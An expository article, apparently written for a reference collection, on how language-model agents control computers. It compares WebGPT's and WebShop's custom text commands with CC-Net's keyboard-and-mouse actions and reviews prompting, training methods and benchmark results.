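# Zero-shot computer control by language models: keyboard and mouse actions versus custom web commands

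## How a language model is connected to a computer, and what zero-shot means

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a computer for a person, for example to search the web, shop, fill in forms or work in desktop software. The model only takes in text (and, in newer models, images) and produces text, so a program around it has to describe what is on the computer, read an action out of the model's reply and carry that action out. An agent works *zero-shot* when it attempts a task from written instructions alone, with no worked examples and no training on that task. Its performance depends partly on which actions the program allows.

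Two early systems gave the model only a few kinds of action. At OpenAI, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave a model a short list of text commands for searching and reading web pages. At Princeton, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated online shop with two kinds of action, searching and choosing. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, objected that systems with such "custom commands" are "limited in scope and do not work on general computer tasks", which need keystrokes and mouse clicks. *WebShop* had already argued the opposite, that clicks and keystrokes are too low-level, and that searching and choosing scale better and transfer more easily to real sites. Both could be right, because the range of tasks a set of actions can handle is separate from how easy the actions are to use.

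### The agent loop

Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, a review of 87 such systems that appeared in March 2026, describe the cycle that all of them run. At step $t$ the computer is in some state, which includes every open file and running process. The agent receives only a partial view of that state, the observation $o_t$, along with the user's instruction $i$. The model picks an action $a_t$, the program executes it, and the next observation shows the result. In symbols,

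$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i)$$

where $\pi$, the policy, is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The run ends when the agent has fulfilled the instruction or reached a limit on steps.

A policy in this basic form has no memory, but an agent may need to know, for example, what it has already put in a shopping basket. Most designs therefore add a history of earlier observations and actions. Long pages and screenshots soon exceed the model's input limit, so designers shorten the history, often to a list of past actions. WebGPT went further and started each step afresh from a written summary, so the model lost anything the summary left out.

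The harness is the program that feeds the model observations, defines its actions and executes them. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that a benchmark score reflects the whole configuration of model, harness, environment and the person who set the task, not just the model. Their main evidence is SWE-agent, a system for repairing software, where redesigning the set of commands changed what a model could do without changing its weights.

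### What the model receives

For web pages, the simplest observation is the HTML, or the DOM, the tree of elements that a browser builds from it. Language models' general training includes a lot of HTML, which helps. But real pages are long and full of styling, so harnesses usually prune them. In *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) kept only a few attributes of each item, such as its identifier, its text and its rough position on a three-by-three grid.

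HTML can also reveal too much. Li and colleagues checked 13 of the harder tasks in MiniWoB++, a collection of small web-page exercises. All 13 were meant to take an agent through several screens, but in five of them the HTML already contained material that a person would see only after a click, which made the task easier for an agent that reads the code. In other cases the HTML contains too little information. The agent built by Kim and colleagues received only HTML, and it did worse on tasks that depend on how the page looks, such as counting shapes.

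An accessibility tree is a text list of the items on a screen, made for the screen readers that blind people use. It is available for desktop programs and phones as well as browsers. Its quality depends on the software's developers, and Sager and colleagues report that the Windows equivalent is often incomplete, especially for older programs.

A screenshot works for anything with a graphical interface, but it leaves out the names and labels in the code. Sager and colleagues favour screenshots for general-purpose agents because visual conventions vary less between programs than code does. They point to Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, where text-based agents succeeded less than 10% of the time and an agent using the image-reading model GPT-4V reached up to 38%. The screenshots may not account for all of that gap, because the systems also ran on different models.

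Sager and colleagues offer the comparison as a hint that visual input matters on real sites. Their survey does not include the caution above.

### What the model can do

Custom commands are the narrowest kind of action. One command such as "send email" can replace a series of clicks, but somebody has to write it, and it works only for the task it was written for.

In an element click, the model names an item in the page's code, for instance "click id=6", and the harness finds the item and clicks it. The model doesn't have to locate the item on the screen. Typing works the same way. Sager and colleagues found that actions on page elements were the most common kind in the systems they reviewed. Kim and colleagues used them too. Their agent had a keyboard and a mouse, but its clicks went to HTML elements.

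Coordinate clicks, together with key presses, are the broadest of the three because the model gives a position in pixels and can reach almost anything visible, including programs whose code it cannot read. The hard part is grounding, or turning an intention such as "open Bob's email" into an action on the right item. Early image-reading models were poor at giving positions, so some harnesses drew numbered boxes on the screenshot and let the model answer with a number, which turns the coordinate click back into an element click.

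Whether the actions are narrow or open-ended is a separate matter from whether they go through text or through the screen. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, compare three routes into a computer:

- An API, or programming interface, offers predictable functions, but only those that a developer has provided.
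- A CLI, or command line, also takes text, yet it opens up the large stock of existing system tools.
- A GUI, the graphical screen interface, works with any program that has one, but every click costs another call to the model.

A command line is a text interface with very wide reach. It also gives clear feedback, since each command returns a code for success or failure. However, *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) warns that command-line actions are harder to undo. Designers can narrow the command line's reach by restricting it to prepared skills. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this on desktop tasks in *GUI vs. CLI* and traced much of the command agents' shortfall to missing skills.

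### Three claims inside "zero-shot"

Nearly all language-model agents start from a model pretrained on a large amount of general text. Developers can then adapt the model to a kind of task by fine-tuning, which changes its weights, or by prompting, which changes only its input. Fine-tuning can use imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to repeat the actions people took in recorded demonstrations. It can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for the outcomes of its own attempts. A few-shot prompt includes a handful of worked examples, and a zero-shot prompt includes none.

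"Zero-shot" can therefore mean that the prompt contains no example, that the model has had no training on this task, or that it has had no training on computer use at all. A model trained extensively on other websites, then given a new one without an example, meets the first two definitions but not the third. It is also hard to establish that a model meets the third, because general training text contains so much HTML.

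Kim and colleagues call their prompting method zero-shot, but for computer tasks they put two to three demonstrations in the prompt (elsewhere they give the average as under two), which makes the agent few-shot. Li and colleagues use "zero-shot" for an agent that receives no expert traces (recordings of the task done correctly), and their prompt meets that standard. However, they designed the prompts on some versions of the tasks and tested on other versions of the same tasks, so the people writing the prompts had already seen the tasks.

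Nakano and colleagues thought a model with only general training could not use their browser because it would not know the command format. Two years later, Li and colleagues explained their own command format in one paragraph of the prompt, and a newer model followed it.

One system in the table, CC-Net, is not a language model. It is the specialised network from *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022).

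| System | Interface | Trained or prompted |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, by Nakano and colleagues | Custom commands | Trained |
| WebShop agents, by Yao and colleagues | Custom commands | Trained |
| CC-Net, from *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* | Coordinate clicks and key presses | Trained |
| RCI, by Kim and colleagues | Element clicks and typing | Prompted, few-shot |
| Agent without demonstrations, by Li and colleagues | Element clicks and typing | Prompted, zero-shot |

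None of the five combines custom commands with prompting alone. WebGPT and RCI differ in interface, training and tasks, so comparing their scores cannot show which of these differences mattered.

### Why the number of steps matters

Suppose someone wants a shirt in medium. With WebShop's actions the purchase takes four commands: search, choose a product, choose the size, buy. With keyboard and mouse it takes about twelve steps, if moving the pointer and clicking count separately: four moves and four clicks (search box, product, size, Buy button), one stretch of typing, the Enter key and two scrolls. Let each step succeed 95% of the time. Then

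$$0.95^{4} \approx 0.81 \qquad 0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

and the purchase goes through 81% of the time with commands and 54% with keyboard and mouse. A harness that merged each move with its click would need eight steps and reach 66%, with the same model in the same shop.

The twelve steps are an illustration. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports measured averages of 10.7 steps for command-line agents and 18.6 for screen agents on 45 phone tasks. That ratio is smaller than in the shirt example, even though the tasks were of a kind that favours the command line.

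Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, a run of $t$ steps succeeds with probability $p^t$, and the length at which success falls to a level $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

rounded up. At 95% per step the chance of success drops below one half at 14 steps; at 99% it does so at 69. Small gains in reliability buy much longer tasks.

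The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. It underestimates the success rate of an agent that notices its errors. If the shopper corrected half its errors before they did harm, its effective reliability would be 97.5% per step, and the twelve-step purchase would succeed 74% of the time (ignoring the extra steps that corrections take).

It is less clear how often agents correct their mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents recover, but it does show that they can fail to correct an error even when the evidence is available.

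An error may also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running sum and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The models did worse on later turns when the record held more wrong answers. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) therefore treats independent errors as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

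The shirt example also assumes that a step is equally reliable in both interfaces, which favours the keyboard and mouse. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a random click would hit a button 200 pixels wide and 40 high about once in 260 tries, because the button covers 8,000 of the 2,073,600 positions. A shop page has only a few dozen buttons, so a random choice from a list of them would be right about once in a few dozen tries. To match the four commands' overall reliability of 81%, the keyboard-and-mouse agent would need to be about 98.3% reliable on each of its twelve steps.

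## WebGPT: ten text commands for searching and reading

OpenAI built WebGPT in 2021 to answer open-ended questions in a paragraph or so, with citations. The underlying model, GPT-3, wrote fluently but tended to "hallucinate" when a task required obscure facts, according to OpenAI's announcement of the system. Nakano and colleagues used Microsoft's Bing search engine to find documents and gave the model a text-only browser to read them. Most of their questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

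### The commands

At each step the model had to write one of ten commands.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Bing and shows the results |
| Clicked on link, with a number | Opens the page behind that link |
| Find in page, with some text | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the passage as a reference, if it is on the page |
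| Scrolled down, by 1, 2 or 3 | Moves down the page |
| Scrolled up, by 1, 2 or 3 | Moves up the page |
| Top | Returns to the start of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the writing phase |
| End: Nonsense or Controversial | Stops without an answer |

The harness ignored any text that wasn't a valid command, but still counted it toward the limit on actions, which was 100 in the main tests. Some of the commands' wording would be hard to guess. For example, a model that wrote "click link 1" would have wasted an action, because the valid command begins "Clicked on link".

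The harness also fetched each page's HTML, stripped it down to the main text, numbered the links and replaced each image with its written description, if it had one. Following a link by its number works like an element click. To prevent copying, the harness removed links to Reddit and to Quora, another question-and-answer site, and blocked any page that contained ten consecutive words from the question or the Reddit answer.

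### From a search to a cited answer

Nakano and colleagues print the text that the model receives partway through a question about training the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. Four actions have already happened: a search for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", a click on an article called "Gifts From Crows", a quote from it, and a return to the search results. The summary now contains:

- the question
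- the saved quote, which describes crows and their relatives as the only animals known to give gifts to humans
- the four past actions
- the title of the current page, the position of the scrollbar and the visible text, with its numbered links
- the number of actions left, 96

The model chooses its fifth action from this text alone. Each step starts afresh, so the model can no longer see the article it opened three actions ago, except for the one sentence it quoted. Quoting therefore let the model keep information for later steps as well as collect references. If it read something useful and didn't quote it, it would have to find the page again.

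Browsing ends when the model issues an "End" command, runs out of actions or reaches a limit on the total length of its quotes. If the model has at least one quote, the harness then shows it the question and the numbered quotes, and the model writes its answer from those.

To show a finished answer, Nakano and colleagues picked another question at random, about why people decided that certain words were "bad". The largest model collected five quotes from three websites, but its answer cites only two, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page. The citations support the answer, which is close to a paraphrase of that page. The page has "parts of our lives that we don't like talking about in public", for example, and the answer has "parts of life that we don't like talking about in public".

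### Training

Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They hired 56 contractors to provide demonstrations and comparisons. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations, in which a contractor answered a question using a graphical version of the same browser, with essentially the same information and actions. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a contractor judged which of two model-written answers was better. A demonstration took around 15 minutes and a comparison around 10, for a total of roughly 5,100 hours.

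Training began with imitation learning on the demonstrations. The team then used about 16,000 of the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives an answer a score $r$ predicting how much people will like it. The scale resembles chess ratings, in that the gap between two scores gives the probability that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

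A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% preference.

WebGPT used these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning and for best-of-64 selection, in which the model produces 64 answers to a question and the reward model picks one. Judges preferred the reinforcement-learning model to the imitation-only model 58% of the time, and best-of-64 to the imitation-only model 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that selection works well because the web is unpredictable, and selection lets the model visit many more sites and judge with hindsight which were useful. Their main results therefore come from imitation learning plus selection.

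More data and larger models helped only gradually. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13 points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 0.09. By the formula above, those gains correspond to being preferred 53% and 52% of the time over a model with half as many demonstrations or parameters.

### How good the answers were

In the main test, contractors compared answers from the 175-billion-parameter model, chosen by best-of-64 selection, with answers that the demonstrators had written using the same browser. The contractors saw both answers with their references and preferred the model's 56% of the time, with ties counting as half. For a second test, Nakano and colleagues removed the citations and hired new contractors, who got only brief instructions. These contractors preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of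 the time.

WebGPT puts more weight on the 56% than on the comparison with Reddit answers. Judges find it hard to check a Reddit answer that has no references, and the difference in style could reveal which answer was which. People on ELI5 also want an original explanation, which the judges were not asked to reward.

Even the 56% should be read with care, because the demonstrator wrote one answer while the model had 64 tries. The model won 56% of comparisons against people and 68% against its imitation-only version. If the rating formula holds across both comparisons, a rough estimate is that the imitation-only version would win about 37% against people with a single try. So WebGPT probably fell somewhat short of its demonstrators on a single run, and selecting from 64 answers made up the difference.

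TruthfulQA, a set of short questions written to trigger common misconceptions, was harder. The best model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The second figure is more useful because "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged caution, gave that reply to 49% of the questions. WebGPT beat GPT-3 on both measures, though people graded WebGPT's answers and an automatic metric graded GPT-3's. WebGPT still did worse than humans, partly because it sometimes quoted unreliable sites. When asked whether a wish made after a dream will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

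A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that browsing itself helped. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 256 questions from the TriviaQA dataset, once with WebGPT's output added to the input and once without it. Accuracy was 69.5% with the output and 58.7% without. This version of WebGPT used only imitation learning, with no selection among answers.

These tests show what a trained model could do with a small text browser. Because none of them varied the commands, they can't show how much of that performance was due to the browser being easy to use.

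### Could a model use the browser without training?

Nakano and colleagues collected demonstrations because they thought a model with only general training would not know the command format. They reported no test of this premise, such as explaining the ten commands to GPT-3 in a prompt. They thought GPT-3 could already comprehend text and compose answers without further training but lacked the format, which a prompt can supply.

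The claim is still plausible for the GPT-3 of 2021, which continued text and had no particular training in following instructions, so a description of the commands might not have been enough. But it soon became less plausible. *Can Current Task-oriented Dialogue Models Automate Real-world Scenarios in the Wild?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes natbot, an open-source program that listed a page's links, buttons and text boxes for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. InstructGPT could then scroll, click and type. The paper gives no success rate, so natbot shows only that the approach could work. It doesn't strictly refute the claim either, because instruction training is itself a kind of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' agent, which picked up its commands from a paragraph of the prompt, and the prompted models that researchers later tried in WebShop are stronger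 evidence.

One might then expect developers to stop training models on search commands. OpenAI didn't. In August 2025 it released two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a browsing tool among the things it taught them after general training. The documentation in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* code repository gives the tool three commands:

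- "search" looks for key phrases.
- "open" opens a page.
- "find" looks for text on a page.

These are close to WebGPT's commands. The tool also shows a long page through a scrollable window, for example 50 lines and then the next 20. It has no "quote" command, because OpenAI trained the models to cite the tool's results directly in their answers. The repository's example code adds each result to the running conversation, whereas WebGPT started again from a summary.

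OpenAI's commercial search tool uses verbs similar to WebGPT's. In late 2026, OpenAI's developer documentation, with GPT-6.2 Astra as the example model, lists the tool's possible actions as "search", "open_page" and "find_in_page". The list doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra was trained on those actions. The gpt-oss models were trained to use "search", "open" and "find", so their use of these actions is not zero-shot in the sense of having had no training on the task, even when the prompt contains no examples.

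The gpt-oss models can also call functions that a developer describes in the prompt. OpenAI supplied functions this way on the retail part of τ-Bench, a test of function calling. At the highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b scored 67.8% and gpt-oss-20b scored 54.8%. This is closer to what Nakano and colleagues doubted, because the prompt describes the commands to the model. But the models still relied on training for the general form of a function call. OpenAI trained them on one message format, harmony, and according to the repository, they "will not work correctly" with any other.

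*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) shows how strong this dependence can be with coding tools. In public logs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, gpt-oss-120b had called an editing tool named "apply_patch" 860 times, although the harness had not defined it. The model had learned a command that the harness lacked, the reverse of WebGPT's supposed problem. When Mavrin asked a gpt-oss model to explore a code repository without defining any tools, it called a particular directory-listing tool in 29% of trials. Defining that tool in the system message, the highest-priority part of the prompt, raised the figure to 99%. Definitions in the developer message, where OpenAI's guide recommends putting them, did not work reliably.

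Mavrin then built a harness with the tools and message format from the model's training. With this harness, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, close to OpenAI's published 60.7%. The larger gpt-oss-120b had solved 26% with a generic harness, compared with a published 62.4%. Mavrin changed the tools and the format together, so the result doesn't show how much each mattered, and search tools might be less sensitive to such changes than coding tools. A prompt can give a recent model new commands, but how reliably the model uses them may depend heavily on its training.

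### What the commands leave out

WebGPT could type only into Bing and into its own "find" and "quote" commands. It could not enter text into a web page, so it could not fill in a form, log in to an account or use a site's own search box. It also could not buy anything or open a spreadsheet, an email program or any other software outside the browser. It could not see pictures or charts, and it received an error message for anything the harness could not convert to text, such as a video.

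Nakano and colleagues saw a safety benefit in the model's limited set of actions, but Lee and colleagues saw a limitation, because the approach needs a specially designed environment and so does not extend easily to other interfaces. More training could improve WebGPT's answers, but it would still have the same ten commands. The gpt-oss browser tool has three commands and is also limited to reading. A model using either set of commands could find the shirt from the earlier example and report its price, but it would have no command for selecting size medium or paying.

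## WebShop: searching and choosing in a simulated shop

In July 2022 Yao and colleagues released WebShop, a simulated shop where an agent reads a request, looks for a matching product, sets options such as size and colour, and buys it. They filled the shop with 1.18 million product listings copied from Amazon, in fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. Crowd workers wrote 12,087 requests, each describing a target product, and the researchers set aside 500 for testing.

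The shop has four types of page: search, results, product and further product details. The search and choose actions are available on different pages.

- search[text] works only on the search page. It brings up 50 products, ten to a page.
- choose[button] works everywhere else. The button can be a product title, an option, "next page", "back to search", a product description or "buy".

The second action is an element click, in which the agent specifies a button by its text. The interface is narrow because the agent can type only into the search box and press only a shop's buttons.

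### How the shop scores a purchase

Buying a product ends the run, and the shop then calculates a reward between 0 and 1:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The price term is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit and 0 otherwise. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The purchase is scored on two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and the price limit. An agent that buys hard-soled waterproof sneakers in the right colour for 80 dollars meets three of these four criteria and scores 3/4.

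The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ is 1 for the right kind of product and 0.5, 0.1 or 0 for the wrong kind. Without it, buying plant-based meat could earn a high reward when the request was for butter, because both may be "non-GMO" and come in packs of two.

Yao and colleagues report a task score, which is the average reward multiplied by 100, and a success rate, which is the share of purchases with a reward of exactly 1. The hard-soled sneakers count as 75 when the task score is averaged and as a failure in the success rate.

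The reward is based on matching words, so it is stricter than a person would be. When the researchers rescored 100 purchases by expert shoppers and accepted synonyms, the average score rose from 81.5 to 89.9.

### The trained agents

Each of the 2022 agents used two fairly small language models, both fine-tuned on 1,012 recorded shopping trips. One learned to write search queries. The other scored every button on the page, and the agent picked a button according to those scores, so it could never press one that didn't exist. In a second version, reinforcement learning on the shop's reward trained the button-scoring model further.

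Imitation learning succeeded 29.1% of the time alone and 28.7% with reinforcement learning added. A simple rule, searching for the whole request and buying the first result without setting any options, succeeded 9.6% of the time. Expert shoppers, the better-performing half of the crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test, succeeded 59.6% of the time.

Reinforcement learning raised the task score from 59.9 to 62.4, but the agent visited fewer pages per run, down from an average of 9.4 to fewer than five, and matched fewer of the requested options. One request was for white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. The agent searched once, opened a product and bought it without choosing a size, for a reward of 0.2. A person doing the same task searched, looked at a product, went back, searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades" and set both options, earning the full reward after eight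 actions.

Extra steps can help a shopper succeed, even though each one is another chance to fail. Experts visited 11.3 pages on average, more than twice as many as the quicker agent, and succeeded twice as often. They used many of their extra steps to compare products and correct a poor search.

### Where the difficulty lay

Yao and colleagues separated searching from choosing by building a perfect chooser. Given a search query, it tried every product in the results with every combination of options, looked up the hidden reward for each, and bought the best. With the rule's query, which was just the text of the request, success rose from 9.6% to 85.4%. With the experts' final queries, it reached 87.8%. Better searching therefore added only 2.4 points, and nearly all the difficulty lay in picking the right product and options from the results.

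The perfect chooser could see the answers and needed hundreds or thousands of steps per request, so it isn't a realistic shopper. Its 85.4% means that a fully correct purchase was usually somewhere in the 50 results. When the researchers searched for the text of a request, the product it described was missing from the 50 results more than half the time, so the chooser must often have found another product that fitted just as well.

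The agent could always press the button it chose, so these failures came mostly from choosing the wrong one. An agent with a keyboard and mouse would face the same choice among products and would also have to click the button accurately.

### From the simulated shop to Amazon and eBay

Yao and colleagues then ran the same agents, without further training, on the live Amazon and eBay sites, using 100 of the test requests. They scored the purchases by hand.

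| Success rate | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Imitation learning | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| People | 59.6% | 65% | 40% |

The paper calls this "zero-shot" transfer, though the agents had plenty of training on shopping.

Hand-written code downloaded each Amazon page, extracted the title, price and options, and rebuilt them as a WebShop page for the agents to use. It also worked out which actions were possible and turned the agent's choice into an Amazon web address. For safety, the agents could only search and open products on the live sites. When an agent chose an option or pressed "buy", the code recorded the choice and sent nothing to the shop.

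The experiment bears on the paper's case for high-level actions, which has three parts. Yao and colleagues blame low-level clicks and keystrokes for making earlier web tasks hard to extend. They regard screen positions as carrying no meaning, whereas an action such as choose[Size 9] does. And they expect it to be easy to write a translator for any new site, so that a trained agent can move there. (The researchers behind CC-Net took the opposite view, that an agent should use a computer as people do.)

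The third part has some support. Success barely changed on Amazon, and the paper describes the new code as "two minor coding additions". But much of the transfer depended on the translator, which somebody had to write for these particular sites. Both sites are also shops, so the test can't show whether searching and choosing would carry over to other kinds of software, such as an email program. The trained agents' lead over the simple rule shrank from about 19 percentage points in WebShop to six or eight on Amazon, probably because Amazon's search engine is better and helped the rule more.

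The test also had no keyboard-and-mouse agent for comparison. Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023) later introduced one, Pix2Act, in *From Pixels to UI Actions*. It saw only screenshots of WebShop. They trained it on the same 1,012 shopping trips, after converting each recorded choice into a click at the centre of the button, with scrolling if the button was off the screen. A search became two actions: clicking the search box, then typing the query and pressing Enter.

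Pix2Act's task score was 46.7, compared with 59.9 for the original imitation-learning agent and 45.6 for the simple rule. The 13-point gap between Pix2Act and the original agent is consistent with high-level actions being easier to learn, but it can't be attributed to the actions alone, because Pix2Act also used a different model and had to read the products from an image.

### ReAct: one worked example in the prompt

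In October 2022, three months after WebShop, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues) tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, in the shop without further training. Shunyu Yao is the first author of both papers. The prompt contained one worked example, the purchase of a three-ounce bottle of bright citrus deodorant for under 50 dollars. It shows a search, then clicks on the first product, the scent, the size and "Buy Now", with the shop's reply after each action. The model had to work out the command format from this example.

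ReAct added an action, "think", with which the model writes a note to itself. If $A$ is the set of actions in the shop and $L$ the set of all texts, the agent chooses from $A \cup L$. A thought changes nothing in the shop, which just returns "OK", but it stays in the model's input and can guide later steps. The deodorant example has two thoughts, one about which product to open and one about which options to select.

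On the 500 test requests, PaLM succeeded 30.1% of the time when the prompt left out the thoughts and 40.0% when it included them. The trained agents had reached 29.1% and 28.7% in the same shop. One example in a prompt matched training on a thousand shopping trips, but PaLM was also far larger than the fine-tuned models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of prompting from that of size. The roughly ten-point gain from including the thoughts is easier to interpret because the model, the shop and the example purchase were the same in both runs.

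In one example, the request was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips under 50 dollars. Without written thoughts, the agent opened the first result, a hundred-pack of strawberry banana crisps for 85 dollars, and immediately bought it, for a reward of 0.125. With them, it noted why the first two results didn't fit, opened the third and chose apple cinnamon in a pack of 16, for a full reward. The thoughts helped here, but they didn't exactly match the agent's actions, since the last one before it chose these options named the pack of 6.

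ReAct is few-shot, and the example in its prompt may matter more than the reasoning steps. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance on tasks such as ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, hurt performance. If the same holds in WebShop, where nearly every purchase follows the same pattern as the deodorant example, then ReAct's 40% is weak evidence about what a model could do from instructions alone.

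### LATS: trying many purchases before settling on one

A ReAct agent makes one attempt and lives with its mistakes. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, let the agent explore. Their method, LATS, builds a tree in which each node is a point in a shopping trip, and it repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a promising point in the tree.
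2. Have the model propose five actions there, and carry out each one.
3. Have the model rate the results. The value of a result is 80% this rating and 20% a measure of how often the model proposed the same action.
4. Continue to a purchase, and use the shop's reward to update the values along the path.
5. If the purchase fell short, have the model write a note on what went wrong, for use in later attempts.

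To pick a point, LATS compares

$$V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of point $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to it, $N(p)$ is the number of visits to the point before it, and $w$ sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. Suppose that $w$ is 1 and the agent has been to a results page ten times. A product with value 0.6 and six visits gets about 1.22, while a product with value 0.4 and one visit gets about 1.92. LATS looks at the second product next, even though it seems worse so far.

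With GPT-3.5, LATS reached a task score of 75.9 and a success rate of 38%, while ReAct on the same model reached 53.8 and 28%. The test had only 50 requests, so these rates amount to 19 successful purchases against 14. Some of the gain comes from having more attempts, since taking the best of 30 ReAct runs raised its success rate to 32%.

LATS kept the two shop commands and did no training, but it needed to make up to 30 purchases per request, see the exact reward for each, and return to an earlier page with its later actions undone, which a real customer can't do. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some environments don't allow such reversals. On a live shopping site, the method would have to stop before "buy" and judge the product without knowing its score.

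### Results in 2025 and 2026

Models trained on WebShop have since far exceeded these figures. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters. The model succeeded on 7.8% of requests with a plain prompt and 19.5% with a ReAct prompt. Reinforcement learning with the paper's method, GiGPO, raised this to 75.2%. The model and the task stayed the same, so the overall gain came from training, not the interface.

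GiGPO makes eight attempts at each request and rewards the attempts that did better than the group's average. It also compares the agent's actions on pages that came up more than once. For example, from the same results page, one attempt might open the second product, go back, and then find the right one by opening the first, while another clicks "next page" and never finds anything. GiGPO then ranks opening the first product above opening the second, and both above "next page". This gives the agent feedback on individual clicks even though the shop gives a reward only at the end.

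*TAPO* (2026) added a training objective to GiGPO and reached 77.9% with a 7-billion-parameter model, well above the expert shoppers' 59.6%. Some of the lead may come from the strict scoring, because the training rewards the model for passing the same word-matching test on which people lost points for synonyms.

For prompted models, the GiGPO paper reports 23.7% for GPT-4o and 35.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Depth Before Breadth* (November 2026) still uses these figures for comparison, but they are a poor guide to what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do with prompting alone. They are also hard to reconcile with the 40% that ReAct reached with PaLM, a far less capable model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences in set-up probably explain some of the gap.

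Step limits, shop sizes and prompts vary between papers. *Depth Before Breadth* stops a run after 15 steps. In a trial for *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a Llama model ran out of steps in 80% of runs under that limit, so the researchers allowed 25. They also used a smaller shop, with 100,000 products instead of 1.18 million, which changes the search results. The prompt in *UOPD* (2026) has no worked example. It contains the request, the current page, a list of the available actions and an instruction to reason before picking one. A model not trained on WebShop could use this prompt zero-shot, and the list means it doesn't have to guess the format, which was Nakano and colleagues' concern about WebGPT.

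Choosing the right product is still the main difficulty. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that revises an agent's harness in response to its failures, and classifies the failures from its WebShop run. The largest group (46%) was purchases of the wrong product, often because the agent settled on a weak match before comparing alternatives. Another 17% were mistakes about colour, such as treating "wine" and "red" as incompatible. Early on, many runs also got stuck rewording searches or paging through results without buying anything. New prompt rules and warnings about repeated searches helped with this, but a special tool for matching colours made no difference.

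## CC-Net: keyboard and mouse control learned from 2.4 million demonstrations

WebGPT and WebShop each had commands for one kind of task. In February 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented CC-Net, a network that operates a web browser with a mouse and keyboard. It learned from demonstrations and practice on the same tasks it was tested on, so it wasn't zero-shot in any sense. Its results show how wide a range of tasks one set of low-level actions can cover, and how much training that took.

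### World of Bits and MiniWoB++

The tasks originate in *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a platform where agents complete web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Crowd workers wrote questions and showed how to answer them on real websites. The platform stored the web traffic so that the sites would stay the same between tests.

The project also produced MiniWoB, a set of small artificial web pages, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high. A page might ask the agent to enter a given username and password and press "login". A program generates a new version of the task for every attempt and gives a reward at the end. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) added harder tasks, such as forms whose layout changes at random, under the name MiniWoB++, which now covers the whole collection.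 DeepMind used 104 tasks, ranging from clicking a button to forwarding an email, playing tic-tac-toe and booking a flight.

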